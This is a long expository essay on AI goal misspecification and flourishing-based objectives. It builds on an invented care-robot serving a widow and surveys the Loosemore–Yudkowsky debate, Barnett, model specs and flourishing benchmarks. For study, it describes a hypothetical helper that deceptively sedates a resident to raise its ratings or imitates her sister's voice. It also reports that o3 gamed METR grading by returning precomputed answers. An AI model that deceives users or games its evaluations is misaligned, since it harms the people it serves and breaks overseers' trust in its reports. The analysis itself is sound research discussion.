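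Regressional failure comes from ordinary measurement error. Any measure is partly the thing itself and partly noise, so whoever picks the highest reading also picks some noise. Suppose the helper tries many evening routines, whose true benefit and measurement error are independent, bell-shaped and equally spread out. A routine that measures 3 points above average will, on average, be only 1.5 points better than average. The council gets less than the measurement suggested, but it has still chosen the best routine on the evidence. This failure becomes dangerous only when the average candidate is terrible, as in Marklund and colleagues' model, where an agent given a score with too little information falls back towards the primordial value, far below what people had before.

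Extremal failure happens when a relation that holds in the ordinary range breaks down outside it. In the helper's first month, residents who gave higher ratings also slept and ate better, but hardly anyone answered 10 every night. A helper that pushes everyone to 10 creates conditions in which no one has checked the relation, and in which sedation might produce the same rating as a good day. Joan's table shows the same pattern. Comfort and total rise together between 4 and 5, so a council that measured only there would have had no reason to doubt its score.

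Causal failure occurs when a measure is correlated with the goal but doesn't cause it. Suppose residents who chat to the helper before breakfast are healthier because people who feel well get up early. Waking Joan at half past six will produce more chats before breakfast, but it won't help her hip. A more capable helper is better at causing the chats. It might also be better at working out what causes what, but if its score counts the chats, it has no reason to act on that knowledge.

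Adversarial failure occurs when someone else exploits the objective to serve their own goals. For example, a grocery company learns that the helper prefers suppliers whose customers report comfortable evenings, so it slips chocolates into orders that arrive just before nine. Its ratings rise and it wins the contract. Making the helper less powerful would not prevent this, because the company is doing the optimising.

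## The view that a capable system will understand what was meant

A human carer told to "provide comfort" would not slip Joan a sedative, even if nobody had forbidden it. Some people expect the same of any machine clever enough to be dangerous. They argue that a system able to outwit a whole city would have to understand people extremely well, and so could not mistake drugged contentment for comfort. If they are right, Williamson's humanoids are impossible, because any mind that good at running the world would also understand a simple request.

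Older arguments for this view concern what an intelligent machine could coherently do, while newer ones start from the fact that language models already follow most ordinary requests roughly as people intend.

### Smiling faces

*The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip* (Loosemore, 2014) retraces an argument that began in 2006 between Yudkowsky and Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist who had written about superintelligent machines. Yudkowsky imagined that programmers had taught a neural network to tell smiling human faces from frowning ones, then hard-wired an AI to produce whatever the network recognised as a smile. The AI would behave well while it was weak. Once it could build things molecule by molecule, it might cover the galaxy with tiny pictures of smiles, because the network responded to these as it did to real faces.

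Hibbard answered that Yudkowsky was assuming an AI intelligent enough to control the galaxy yet too unintelligent to tell a tiny smiley face from a human one. Both can be true, though they sound contradictory, because the AI in the example has two parts and only one of them needs to be unintelligent. The network supplies the score, and the planner works out how to raise it. The planner can do this even if it can distinguish a molecular picture from a person.

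The notation from the council's case makes the point more exactly. Let $\tilde r(o)$ stand for the system's own best estimate of how much its designer would value outcome $o$. As the system learns about people, $\tilde r$ should get closer to the designer's real values, $r^*$. But a maximiser picks the policy with the highest expected proxy score, and $\tilde r$ plays no part in that calculation. Understanding people only helps the system forecast what its actions will lead to. With invented figures, Joan's helper might face this choice one evening:

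| What the helper could do | Rating it expects at nine | Its estimate of the chance that the council would approve |
|---|---|---|
| Talk with Joan for an hour | 7.4 | 95% |
| Ring her sister | 6.9 | 97% |
| Order a sedative and call it a vitamin | 9.8 | under 1% |

A more capable helper would fill in both columns more accurately but still choose by the rating. Hibbard's objection works only if the helper chooses by the last column, and someone has to build it to do that.

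Yudkowsky doubted that better training pictures would solve the problem. Even with a million labelled examples, the simplest rule that fits them might also accept some tiny smiley face that an AI could engineer. If the rule excluded all such faces, the AI would still make as many smiling human faces as the available matter allowed.

A more promising repair is what Loosemore calls checking code, a part of the program that compares the AI's plans with what the programmers say they intended. Yudkowsky thought this was an extremely good idea but saw that it could fail, because an AI told to maximise its programmers' satisfaction with the code might find it easiest to rewire their brains. Loosemore finds this odd, and asks why an AI that has to check with its programmers before acting would rewire their brains before checking.

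Both men have a point, because they are describing different checks. If approval is one more outcome to maximise, the AI can get it by rewiring people. But if the AI may take no drastic step until its programmers, as they are now, have agreed to it, rewiring them first breaks the rule. The second check is much safer, but the council would still find it hard to draft, because the helper could describe the sedative as a calming supplement and get a tired official to agree without breaking the rule as written.

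### The nanny who will not listen

Loosemore's paper takes its title from Gary Marcus's remark in the New Yorker in 2012 that an all-powerful computer programmed to maximise human pleasure might put everyone on an intravenous dopamine drip. In a similar scenario from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the research group Yudkowsky belongs to, a superintelligence rewires people so that they are happiest sitting quietly in jars. Loosemore replies that we would question the sanity of a person who seriously proposed this, so it is strange to call a machine that proposes it superintelligent.

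Loosemore traces these scenarios to the assumption that people will build what he calls a Canonical Logical AI. In such a machine, each symbol stands for something definite in the world, rules of logic combine the symbols into statements, and a separate component holds the goals and maximises expected utility. He thinks that people who imagine such machines also give them a "doctrine of logical infallibility". Under this doctrine, a machine that meets strong evidence that its conclusion is unsound cannot consider that its reasoning may have gone wrong.

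Loosemore argues that a superintelligent machine would know its own weaknesses. Abstract terms such as "happiness" may not match anything definite, its probabilities may be wrong, and it sometimes stops a search for lack of time when a longer one might have led to a different conclusion. So it would have to believe that it often makes mistakes while acting as though it never did. He imagines the programmers explaining to the nanny that the dopamine drip is such a mistake, and says the scenario works only if the nanny answers that it doesn't care.

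Loosemore finds the doctrine in a thought experiment from Muehlhauser and Helm's *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*. Their "Golem Genie" has enormous power and takes its instructions completely literally. He objects that a genie powerful enough to reshape the world would also know that its reasoning was fallible.

His alternative is a mind in which many weak constraints jointly determine behavior. Suppose the helper weighs forty considerations, scoring each from −1 to +1. The sedative scores +1 for the comfort Joan reports and −1 on twenty-five others, such as honesty, her consent and the risk of a fall with her bad hip. If the remaining fourteen are neutral, the total is −24. Ringing her sister might score +0.3 on thirty of the forty, for a total of +9. These totals are a simplification, since Loosemore expects such a system to settle into a state that roughly satisfies its constraints,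 without explicit utility calculations being central. No single consideration can determine the decision, which is why he thinks such systems would be less brittle.

Loosemore counts about seven billion human beings as working examples of this design, and finds no working general intelligence of the logical kind. This is decent evidence about which design can be made to work, but weaker evidence about safety, because no human has had the power to remake the world, and some have done terrible things with much less. Spreading the decision over forty considerations also does not protect anything left out of the forty, which a strong optimiser could still use up.

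His bet on architecture has held up fairly well. Language models are neural networks that store information across billions of numbers, which makes them much closer to his design than to a list of logical statements. But developers adjust those numbers to raise an explicit score, so the single point of failure he wanted to remove may have moved from the machine's reasoning into its training.

### Knowing and caring

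The most common answer to Loosemore is that he has confused beliefs with goals. A contributor to *Is the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility Taken Seriously?*, an online exchange in which Loosemore took part, says that nobody holds the doctrine. On this account, the nanny listens to the protests, updates its beliefs, and understands that its programmers now regard its goal as a mistake. It carries on because they programmed it to make people happy, not to want what its programmers want. Another contributor suggests that Loosemore's real target should be called goal infallibility. The nanny can doubt every belief it has about how to produce a certain brain chemistry, but arguments about human rights have no bearing on whether it has produced that chemistry.

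Rob Bensinger of MIRI summarized this answer in the slogan "the genie knows, but doesn't care." Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, reads Bensinger's essay as describing an obedient genie, which cares intensely about the objective it was given but not at all about what the person who wrote it had in mind. Bensinger adds that programmers write the first version of the system when neither they nor it fully understands human values, and that this imperfect version continues to determine what the system does long after the system is clever enough to see the flaw. Telling the system to adopt better values once it understands them doesn't solve the problem, because somebody has to write that instruction too and specify what counts as better.

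People offer a rough precedent, since they understand the process that made them but feel no obligation to it. MIRI's technical agenda, which Barnett quotes, points out that humans have learned what natural selection "intended" sex for but have not concluded that contraceptives are abhorrent.

Loosemore was not persuaded. In the same exchange he says that he coined the phrase to describe a machine that knows its plan conflicts with everything people mean by its goal and goes ahead anyway, so calling this a matter of goals only repeats what he finds incoherent. He then concedes that some planning mechanisms would produce the dopamine drip. But he denies that such a machine could ever become dangerous, because it would behave just as foolishly throughout its development and would never learn enough to outsmart anyone.

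This argument is about engineering, and it is stronger than the charge of incoherence. A helper that took every request literally would soon fail. Asked to order potatoes, it might order one or far too many, and the council would send it back. Developers discard such systems early, so the ones that remain have had long practice at guessing what people mean.

But the faults that worry MIRI need not show up in ordinary errands. A helper whose goal is people's comfort and one whose goal is high ratings will order the same potatoes and book the same appointments. The ratings helper will also ask for clarification when a request is vague, since bad guesses lead to complaints. The two behave differently only when the ratings helper finds an easy way to get high ratings without making people comfortable, which may not happen until it is considerably more capable. Shah and colleagues' shield-collecting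 agent was competent at its game and still had the wrong goal. Loosemore's argument rules out machines that misunderstand things in general, but it gives much less assurance about a machine that is right about nearly everything in testing.

### What language models changed

For years, neither side of this dispute had a system to examine. Then, in 2023, OpenAI released GPT-4, a language model that gave reasonable answers to most everyday moral questions and did more or less what people meant when they asked for things. Barnett argued that MIRI's members should therefore think alignment is easier than they had previously thought.

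Barnett separates the task of producing a function that rates outcomes about as reliably as an ordinary person would from the task of getting an AI to maximise that function. He thinks MIRI used to call both tasks hard, and that GPT-4 had shown the first to be easier than expected. He complained that many readers misunderstood this argument. He does not claim that MIRI expected a superintelligence to be ignorant of human values, or that GPT-4 cares about them.

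Barnett thinks it matters that anyone can consult the function that judges outcomes. A machine might understand human values perfectly and still be useless as a judge because it might lie or keep quiet, whereas developers can describe an outcome to GPT-4 and get a usable judgment. He cites a 2017 talk in which Nate Soares of MIRI discussed the Disney film *Fantasia*, where Mickey Mouse orders an enchanted broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room. Soares called this fairly realistic for a fictional depiction of AI. Barnett did not expect AI systems of the near future to fail dramatically at tasks like filling a cauldron.

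This argument also depends on when machines learn to understand language. In 2010 Yudkowsky endorsed a remark that controlling Earth's destiny was only modestly harder than understanding an English sentence. If machines learned to understand English only just before they could take over, nobody could use that understanding to make them safe. Bensinger has acknowledged that he and Yudkowsky did not expect such good language ability so early. Barnett guesses that this is partly why they thought objectives were so hard to specify.

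In the comments on *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Yudkowsky replies that he never thought a superintelligence would find it hard to predict what people approve of. He says the complexity of human wishes matters because developers have to get something equally complex into the system's preferences, and the ability to predict people doesn't put it there. Another participant compares GPT-4 to a telephone. A very short program could dial a random number and ask whoever answers what is good, but nobody would think this had solved part of alignment. Defenders of Barnett's position respond that a stranger on the telephone is slow and knows nothing about the situation, while a language model can be part of the system that makes the decision.

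Barnett has shown more than the telephone comparison implies, at least in reply to Marklund and colleagues' theorem. A short program can carry a lot of information about what the designer wants if it calls a model trained on a large part of what people have written. The council's minimum of 2.33 million bits looks much easier to meet when such a model produces the score. It remains doubtful whether the information covers outcomes as strange as the drug that removes grief, about which people have written very little.

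One participant in the discussion argues that whether a system acquires the intended goal depends on how simple that goal is to specify, given everything the system knows, compared with other goals that would do equally well in training. Suppose that training favours simpler goals, so that each extra bit needed to specify a goal halves its chances. If comfort takes 30 bits and high ratings take 20, the odds are $2^{10}$, or 1,024 to 1, in favour of ratings. A better understanding of people might reduce these to 18 and 8 bits, making both goals much easier to specify but leaving the odds unchanged. The figures are invented and real training may not work this way, but the example shows why understanding alone need not help.

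Some participants question the distinction between predicting what people want and wanting it too. Stephen McAleese points out that developers often start a reward model from a language model, so the reward model can draw on whatever the language model has learned about people. Another participant asks what anyone knows about the internals of these systems that justifies saying they only predict human preferences and don't share them. This is a fair challenge to both sides, since nobody in the exchange has a test that would tell the two apart.

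Vojta Kovarik, who sympathises with MIRI, concedes that current language models do care about our preferences, which many others deny. He doubts that more powerful models will care robustly, by which he means having no other aims mixed in, generalising correctly, and holding up under much greater optimisation pressure. He would become more hopeful if developers could make models that users can't trick into breaking their rules, without adding input or output filters.

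A year later, Barnett restated his case in terms of how models behave. He says language models usually carry out instructions as the user intended, and that the old fear of a machine rigidly pursuing a flawed goal to its extreme describes them poorly. That seems right for ordinary use, and it is evidence against the expectation that systems at this level of ability would take instructions too literally. It is weaker evidence about the conditions that Kovarik lists.

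### Putting the meaning into words

Developers now act on something like Barnett's view. They describe in ordinary prose how they want a model to behave, and rely on it to understand what they mean.

Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models was published in January 2026. Anthropic asks Claude to give weight to a user's long-term flourishing as well as to what the user wants now. It considers reliance on Claude acceptable where the person would endorse it on reflection. Claude should give emotional support to someone who comes for it, while showing that it cares about the person having other good sources of support. Anthropic also warns against paternalism and moralising, and wants Claude generally to lean towards a person's autonomy when a legal activity endangers only that person.

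OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec. In October 2025 the company added a section on respecting people's ties to the real world, which discourages language or behaviour that could isolate users or make them emotionally reliant on the assistant. If a request seems to conflict with the user's longer-term goals, OpenAI wants the model to say so briefly and then respect the user's decision.

Either document would give Joan's helper much better guidance than the nine o'clock rating. Both name the harm the council forgot, which is that Joan may lose her friends if she spends her evenings pleasantly with the helper. They also leave a lot to judgement. In the month after a funeral, it is hard to know what Joan would endorse on reflection, and she may sincerely say she would rather talk to the helper than to her sister.

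At Anthropic and OpenAI, such a text affects the model through training examples and scores, so its influence depends on how many of these there are and what else the developer is rewarding. Anthropic uses its constitution at several stages of training and has Claude help write the training material, including conversations where the principles apply, replies that fit them, and rankings of possible replies. OpenAI has trained reasoning models to recall the relevant parts of its written policies and think them through before answering.

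Raters compared the two replies to Joan 1,000 times and preferred the soothing one to the offer to ring her sister 750 times, so the reward model scored it 1.10 higher. Suppose the council gives another model a passage about reliance, asks it to compare the same replies 1,000 times, and finds that it prefers the call to her sister 800 times. Trained on those judgements alone, the reward model would score the call higher by $\ln(0.8/0.2)$, or about 1.39. If the council pools the two sets, the soothing reply wins 950 of 2,000 comparisons and the call leads by only 0.10. A resident who read the passage about reliance could not tell whether her helper had been trained using the raters' judgements, the other model's, or both.

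Plain-language instructions can specify what a system should refuse to do, whatever the result. The older debate mostly ignored this advantage. *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be* argues that safety will depend mainly on an AI's motivation to reject rogue actions, and much less on whether it wants the same long-term future as we do. A helper that won't deceive residents won't give them a false vitamin, even if it discovers that doing so would raise the average. Because it refuses whatever the result, the helper also falls outside Marklund and colleagues' theorem. The essay adds that such motives need not resemble human ones, as long as they produce safe behaviour on the dangerous inputs the AI actually meets.

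### What would settle it

Much of this disagreement comes from treating three claims as one: that a system can state what people meant, that training makes that meaning the system's goal, and that the system still acts on that goal when it finds something else that scores better.

The claim that systems can state the intended meaning is well supported for everyday cases. To test it properly, the council could write cases that no model has seen, ask a panel of residents to judge them, and check whether a model agrees with the panel as often as an ordinary resident does. The cases should include strange ones, since a model might do as well as people on questions about potatoes and visits but badly on questions about grief-removing drugs. Residents may disagree about the strange cases, and then there is no single intended meaning for the model to state.

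Good behaviour is weak evidence that training has made the intended meaning a system's goal, since a system whose goal was approval would behave the same way. Better evidence would come from situations where the two goals lead to different behaviour, such as a night when the helper can do Joan some good that no rating will record. Researchers could also look for the goal inside the model, though they would need to show that altering what they found changed the model's behaviour as predicted.

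Some evidence already suggests that a system may not act on what it knows. METR, an organisation that tests the abilities of advanced AI models, reported in 2025 that recent models were gaming its programming tasks. In one case, OpenAI's o3 was supposed to write a fast program, but it found the correct answer that the grading software had already worked out and returned that instead. When METR's researchers asked models about such behaviour, the models could say that it was not what users wanted. Hibbard's objection doesn't fit this case, because the system did the wrong thing despite understanding well enough what was wanted.

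A model that condemns a trick afterwards may not have considered the question while it was working, so METR's finding doesn't prove that o3 knowingly defied anyone. Asking o3 mid-task, or reading its reasoning as it worked, would give better evidence. METR also used programming tasks with automatic graders, which reward this kind of trick, so the finding may not extend to other tasks or to o3's successors. Still, ignorance of what was meant doesn't seem to be the whole problem, because plain instructions should then stop the gaming, and in Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues' tests they only reduced it.

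A direct test would keep the helper's instructions fixed and let it search through ten possible plans each evening, then a thousand, then a hundred thousand. After each round, nurses who never see the ratings would judge what it did, and researchers would separately ask the helper what the council had meant. If its answers stayed correct while the nurses judged its actions to be getting worse, understanding would not be enough. The test would have to be large, because a helper in constant use needs to be very reliable. If it acts as intended on 999 evenings in 1,000, and each evening is independent of the last, it has less than a 3% chance of serving Joan for ten years without a lapse. Across the city, it would fail about 400 people a night.

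## The view that flourishing should be measured and made the aim

Suppose the council's helper does exactly what the council intended every night for ten years, without gaming its rating or harming anyone. Joan might still be no better off than if the council had given her a radio. Some researchers would count that as a failure. They want developers to design AI systems to promote people's flourishing as deliberately as they now design them to avoid harm. Developers would need to define flourishing, measure it, and use the measurements to build and judge the systems.

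### Why avoiding harm may not be enough

Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026), in *Positive Alignment*, make the fullest case for measuring flourishing and making it the aim of AI systems. The group includes academics and researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. They compare AI safety to psychology, which spent most of the twentieth century diagnosing and treating illness. A good test for depression doesn't show what a good life is, and psychologists later founded positive psychology to study that. Laukkonen and colleagues call the prevention of harm "negative alignment". They credit it with successes, such as models that now refuse more than 97% of harmful requests, but they think preventing harm isn't enough to help people flourish.

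Part of the gap is that prohibitions set only a minimum standard. A helper can keep every rule and still flatter Joan each evening. Training on people's preferences won't necessarily fix this, since people often prefer flattery to truth and a quick answer to understanding. Prohibitions also get harder to write as systems do more, because somebody has to foresee each harm. A system with a positive aim might cope with a case that nobody listed. Safety rules also contain values, whether or not the developer notices them. If a model refuses to help build a bomb but helps a factory farm run more efficiently, that behavior reflects a position on animals.

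Laukkonen and colleagues concede that people agree about harms much more readily than about the good life. Mistakes about the good life also do more damage. If the council wrongly forbids the helper to discuss painkillers, Joan is annoyed and rings the chemist instead, but if it wrongly decides that a good life is a sociable one, the helper will spend ten years pushing solitary people into lunch clubs.

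### What comfort is worth

Philosophers usually sort accounts of what makes a life go well into three families. Hedonists say that well-being is pleasure and the absence of pain. On that view Joan's comfort tonight is good in itself, and the only reason to deny it to her is that it would cost her, or somebody else, more comfort later. Desire theorists say that a life goes well when people get what they want, or what they would want if they were calm and well informed. Comfort then matters only as far as Joan wants it, and she may want to grieve properly even though it hurts. Objective-list theorists say that some things, such as friendship, knowledge and autonomy, are good for people whether or not they want or enjoy them. For them comfort is at most one item on the list. (Laukkonen and colleagues add a fourth family, perfectionism, which identifies flourishing with the excellent use of human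 capacities such as courage and practical wisdom.)

The best-known argument against hedonism is the experience machine, from Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). The machine could give people any experience they like. They would float in a tank with electrodes on their brains, believing they were writing a great novel or making a friend. Nozick thought we would have reason to refuse to plug in, because we want to do things as well as feel that we are doing them, and because we want contact with something real. If he was right, experience isn't all that matters.

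A helper could offer a small version of this machine. Suppose Joan's sister rings one evening, and on another the helper imitates her sister's voice so well that Joan never finds out. Both calls please her equally and have the same after-effects, and she answers 8 on both nights. A hedonist has to count the two evenings as equally good for her. A desire theorist can say that the second was worse, because Joan wanted to talk to her sister and didn't. An objective-list theorist can add that she held a false belief and lacked real company. By training on the nine o'clock average, the council has adopted the hedonist's view without discussing it.

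People may refuse to enter Nozick's experience machine partly because they dislike change. Felipe De Brigard's *If You Like It, Does It Matter If It's Real?* (2010) asked students to imagine that they were already living in such a machine and to say whether they wanted to leave. About half would have stayed. This weakens Nozick's case but hardly vindicates hedonism, since the other half were willing to give up a life they knew for a real one they knew nothing about.

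Laukkonen and colleagues decline to pick a theory. They expect the parts of flourishing to support one another, with virtues helping people reach meaningful goals, which then bring satisfaction and happiness. This is often true, and the approach lets designers proceed. But it doesn't help with the imitated call, where the theories imply different actions and the helper has to choose one.

### Twelve questions

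In 2017 Tyler VanderWeele, who directs the Human Flourishing Program at Harvard, proposed a way to start measuring flourishing without settling the philosophical debate about what it is. He looked for things that nearly everyone wants and values for their own sake, and named five domains: happiness and life satisfaction, physical and mental health, meaning and purpose, character and virtue, and close social relationships. He added a sixth, financial and material stability, as a means of sustaining the other five. *Human Flourishing in Cross Cultural Settings* (Wȩziak-Białowolska, McNeely and VanderWeele, 2019) examined a five-domain Flourish Index and a six-domain Secure Flourish Index in the United States, China, Sri Lanka, Cambodia and Mexico.

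The measure has two questions for each domain, and people answer each from 0 to 10. They rate, for example, how happy they usually feel, how worthwhile they find the things they do, and how often they worry about food, safety or housing. The score is the average of the twelve answers. The council's evening question resembles one or two of the twelve.

VanderWeele, Johnson and colleagues (2025), in *The Global Flourishing Study*, report the answers of 202,898 people in 22 countries. National average flourishing scores ranged from 5.89 in Japan to 8.10 in Indonesia, with the United Kingdom at 6.79 and the United States at 7.11. Earlier research on life satisfaction had found a U-shape, with the young and the old doing better than people in middle age. Here, flourishing was flat from 18 to 49 and then rose, reaching 7.36 among people over 80. Married people averaged 7.34, widowed people 7.17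 and divorced people 6.85. People who attended religious services more than once a week averaged 7.67, compared with 6.86 for those who never went. These group averages don't show what caused the differences. A single round of interviews also can't show whether today's young people will do better as they age. *Cohort update* describes a second and a third wave of the study, which follows the same people over time.

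The most useful finding for anyone designing an objective is that a country can do well in one domain of flourishing and poorly in another. Richer countries often reported more financial security but less meaning and poorer relationships. VanderWeele and colleagues don't claim that wealth causes a loss of meaning. But a system that raised incomes and tracked only incomes could easily miss such a loss, and so could one that tracked only the average of all twelve answers.

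As with the council's nightly rating, people's answers to these questions can improve because they have come to expect less. Joan could have no friends and still fully agree that "My relationships are as satisfying as I would want them to be." The economist Amartya Sen has long made this objection to measuring welfare by pleasure or desire. VanderWeele and colleagues acknowledge that self-reports can be biased and that people in different countries may read the questions and the scale differently, so they warn against treating the national averages as rankings. Lowered expectations are less of a problem in a survey, since an interviewer who calls once a year has almost no influence over what Joan wants, while a helper that talks to her every day has a great deal.

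### Valleys instead of fences

Laukkonen and colleagues define positive alignment as developing AI systems that remain safe and cooperative while actively supporting human and ecological flourishing. They want this done in a "pluralistic, polycentric, context-sensitive, and user-authored way". Polycentric means that many legitimate bodies oversee the systems, and user-authored means that people set their own aims, which is meant to prevent paternalism.

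They explain the idea using attractors, a term from dynamical systems theory for states that a system tends to settle into, as a marble settles at the bottom of a bowl. They picture all the ways an AI system could behave as a landscape. On one side are valleys for flattery, manipulation and invented facts, and safety rules are ridges that keep the marble out of them. Beyond the ridges is a wide plain where behaviour is merely not unsafe, and the marble can come to rest anywhere. Positive alignment would add several valleys on the far side, for the different ways in which people live well. A system drawn towards these valleys would move away from flattery without needing another safety rule.

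This picture is attractive, but Laukkonen and colleagues don't derive it from measurements of any model. Their supporting evidence, that positive psychology can reduce psychiatric symptoms as well as improve healthy lives, is about people. A valley in the wrong place would also hold the marble just as firmly, so a model could be equally stable with the wrong aims. They partly guard against this by rejecting any single measure of well-being as a target to maximise and by wanting developers to keep revising the aims.

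Laukkonen and colleagues make practical proposals for the whole life of a model. Developers now clean training text mainly by removing bad material. Laukkonen and colleagues would also add more good material, such as ethical writing from many cultures and examples of people helping one another well, and would generate examples where few exist. They want to do this from the first and largest stage of training, because much of a model's moral and cultural competence forms then and later correction may not fully override it.

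For later training, they favour scoring traits such as honesty and helpfulness separately rather than combining them into one number. They also want training data that follow a relationship over a long time, so that a model can learn when to disagree, defer or step back. In Joan's case, such a record might show a good helper talking with her every night in the month after the funeral, and by the following winter doing little more than reminding her that choir is on Thursday. The council trained its helper on ten-minute practice conversations, which could not show this change. Memory would also help if the helper used it to distinguish Joan's long-term projects from her passing impulses.

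To find out whether this works, Laukkonen and colleagues would test how models reason about moral dilemmas and, more importantly, follow users over months. Because that is slow, they also look for early signs of later flourishing. One is "scaffolded success", in which the system helps someone finish a task while building the skill to do it alone. If Joan's husband always handled the gas bill, the helper could pay it in seconds or teach her to do it over a few months, and only the teaching would count as scaffolded. This measure would catch some forms of dependence that a satisfaction rating rewards. But Joan is 78 and may reasonably prefer to spend her time learning something else.

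*Position* (2026), a paper calling for language models optimised for well-being, suggests asking consenting users how they are doing days or weeks after a conversation. It would use the answers first to evaluate systems, and to train them only once researchers have validated the answers. It also asks for tests of whether repeated conversations increase regret, entrench a belief or deepen reliance. Evaluating first is wise, because the follow-up question is an independent check on a system only while nobody trains on the answers. Once they determine the system's score, training could reward it for charming people shortly before they are asked. The council would do well to keep some questions permanently out of training.

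### Return on Flourishing

In August 2026, Ruan, Teubner and Bremen (2026), in *Optimising for Flourishing*, turned the aim into formulas. Their starting point is a Flourishing State Vector, a list of six scores for each person or organisation $i$: physical, emotional, financial, relational, spiritual and planetary well-being. A function $f$ combines them into one number:

$$F_i = f(PW_i, EW_i, FW_i, RW_i, SW_i, PLW_i).$$

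For a whole population they add these numbers up, giving each person or organisation a weight $\omega_i$:

$$F = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \omega_i F_i.$$

The weights can favour people who are badly off. Ruan and colleagues also write $F$ as a weighted sum of the six dimensions, with weights that add up to 1 and represent society's priorities. Who should choose those weights is both a political and a technical question.

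Supporters of this view pair survey answers with other records, partly because surveys are slow and partly because people can lose things without feeling it. Someone's loneliness score might stay the same while they spend fewer hours with family and have fewer people to call when they are ill. Records of visits and club attendance could show this. These records also need careful interpretation, since a rise in the use of mental-health services may mean that more people are ill or that more of them can get help.

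Return on Flourishing (RoF) then compares the gain with its cost:

$$RoF = \frac{\Delta F}{C}.$$

Suppose the helper costs the council £8 million a year, or £20 per resident, and raises average flourishing by 0.10 points, which is 0.005 points per pound. If lunch clubs cost £5 per resident and raise the average by 0.04 points, they achieve 0.008 points per pound. The clubs do more good per pound, but the helper does more in total, so the council also has to consider how else it could spend the £6 million it would save by choosing the clubs.

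The figure depends heavily on how the council calculates $\Delta F$. Ruan and colleagues define it as the later level minus the earlier one, $F_{t+1} - F_t$. But a year after her husband's death, Joan would probably feel somewhat better even without a helper, and this calculation would credit the helper with that improvement. Elsewhere they ask for a comparison with what would have happened otherwise. That is the right comparison, but it requires a similar group of residents without the helper.

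They also propose putting flourishing into the objective of an AI system:

$$R = \alpha \Pi + \beta F,$$

where $\Pi$ is profit, engagement or output, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are weights. They expect $\beta$ to approach 1 as advanced AI makes goods abundant. Until then, enough profit can make up for a loss of flourishing. With both weights at 0.5, a change that adds 3 to $\Pi$ and takes 2 from $F$ still raises $R$ by 0.5.

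Ruan and colleagues are aware of the danger, and say that RoF is not "a ready-made universal reward function". They want people to use it as an aid to decisions, and would ordinarily approve or expand an AI system only if it meets five conditions:

1. Its total return is positive compared with what would have happened without it.
2. No important dimension falls below a threshold agreed in advance.
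3. No group that it substantially affects suffers an unacceptable loss.
4. The result holds up under other reasonable weights, measures and time periods.
5. It does at least as well as the feasible alternatives.

They illustrate the five rules with an invented firm that brings AI into about 2,000 jobs. Output rises by 15% and errors fall by 12%, but the affected workers report less autonomy, security and meaning. An ordinary business case would justify the change. Under the rules, the firm has to redesign it, for example by guaranteeing retraining and leaving important decisions with people.

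Keeping the formula out of the machine's own objective removes the most direct form of Goodhart's law, but a council that tries fifty versions of its helper and keeps the one with the highest RoF is still optimising for RoF, only more slowly. Nobody has yet tested the framework in the field, and Ruan and colleagues say its weights still need calibrating.

### Adding up the domains or protecting the worst

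The thresholds matter because, in a sum, a gain in one part of life can offset a loss in another. As an illustration with invented scores, the council might compare two plans for Joan on VanderWeele's six domains. In one, the helper keeps her company all day. In the other, it gets her out of the house and spends some of her money on taxis.

| Domain | Now | Constant company | Getting out |
|---|---|---|---|
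| Happiness | 5 | 10 | 6 |
| Health | 5 | 7 | 6 |
| Meaning | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| Character | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Relationships | 6 | 3 | 7 |
| Finances | 7 | 7 | 6 |
| **Sum** | 35 | 39 | 38 |
| **Minimum** | 5 | 3 | 6 |
| **Geometric mean** | 5.77 | 6.10 | 6.32 |

The sum of Joan's six scores ranks constant company first, even though constant company halves her score for relationships. The minimum, which counts only her worst domain, ranks getting out first and constant company below leaving her alone. The geometric mean (the sixth root of the product of the six scores) also ranks getting out first, but it ranks constant company above leaving her alone.

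Maximising only the lowest score fails when nothing can raise that score. If Joan's hip keeps her health at 4 whatever anyone does, a helper that maximised the minimum would have no reason to stop her happiness from falling from 9 to 4. Ruan and colleagues avoid this by keeping the total and adding thresholds. With a threshold of 5 in every domain, constant company fails and getting out passes. Thresholds still allow some decline, since a resident's relationships could fall from 9 to 5 without breaching one.

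None of these rules protects what the council hasn't measured. The twelve questions don't ask about freedom, though the wider survey does. Take the trade-off that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell used, in which the squares of all the attributes can't exceed a fixed limit, and give Joan seven attributes: the six domains, plus freedom to decide how she spends her day. Each starts at 5, so the squares add up to 175, and that is the limit. A helper that maximises the lowest of the six measured domains will raise all of them to

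$$\sqrt{175/6} \approx 5.40$$

and reduce her freedom to 0. A helper that maximises their sum will do exactly the same. Her real total, with freedom included, falls from 35 to 32.4, while the measured minimum improves. The council could add freedom to the list, and Ruan and colleagues designed theirs so that people can extend it, but somebody has to notice the omission first.

### Marking the models

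Hilliard, Jagadeesh and colleagues (2025) tried to score AI models on this basis in *Measuring AI Alignment with Human Flourishing*. Their Flourishing AI Benchmark, directed by the company Gloo, has 1,229 questions covering VanderWeele's six domains and a seventh, faith and spirituality, although VanderWeele treats religious community as a route to flourishing rather than a part of it.

A model gets three marks in each of seven dimensions. The objective mark is the share of factual or multiple-choice questions it answers correctly. For the subjective mark, it answers open questions such as "How can I tell if I am isolating myself too much?" Other language models, each playing an expert in the field, judge the replies using 25 weighted yes-or-no questions, such as whether the reply is practical or encourages harmful behaviour. Raw results range from −103 to 32.5. Negative results become 0,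 and positive ones are scaled proportionally so that 32.5 becomes 100. A harmful reply and one that merely declines to help therefore both score 0. The tangential mark covers replies to questions from other dimensions. For example, if a reply about retirement savings mentions talking to one's family, the relationships judge marks it too. The score for each dimension is the geometric mean of its three marks, and the overall score is the geometric mean of the seven dimension scores.

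None of the 28 models that Hilliard and colleagues tested in 2025 reached the overall target of 90, which they admit is somewhat arbitrary. OpenAI's o3 scored highest, with 72. Across all the models, the average score was 81 for finances and only 35 for faith. o3 scored 43 for faith, which combined 74 for factual knowledge of religions, 43 for open questions and 25 for replies to other questions that touched on faith.

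Hilliard and colleagues chose the geometric mean so that strength in one area couldn't hide weakness in another, but it does this less than they suggest. The ordinary average of o3's seven scores is 73, and the geometric mean is less than two points lower, even though one of the scores is 43. A moderate weakness barely lowers the geometric mean, though a score near zero would lower it sharply.

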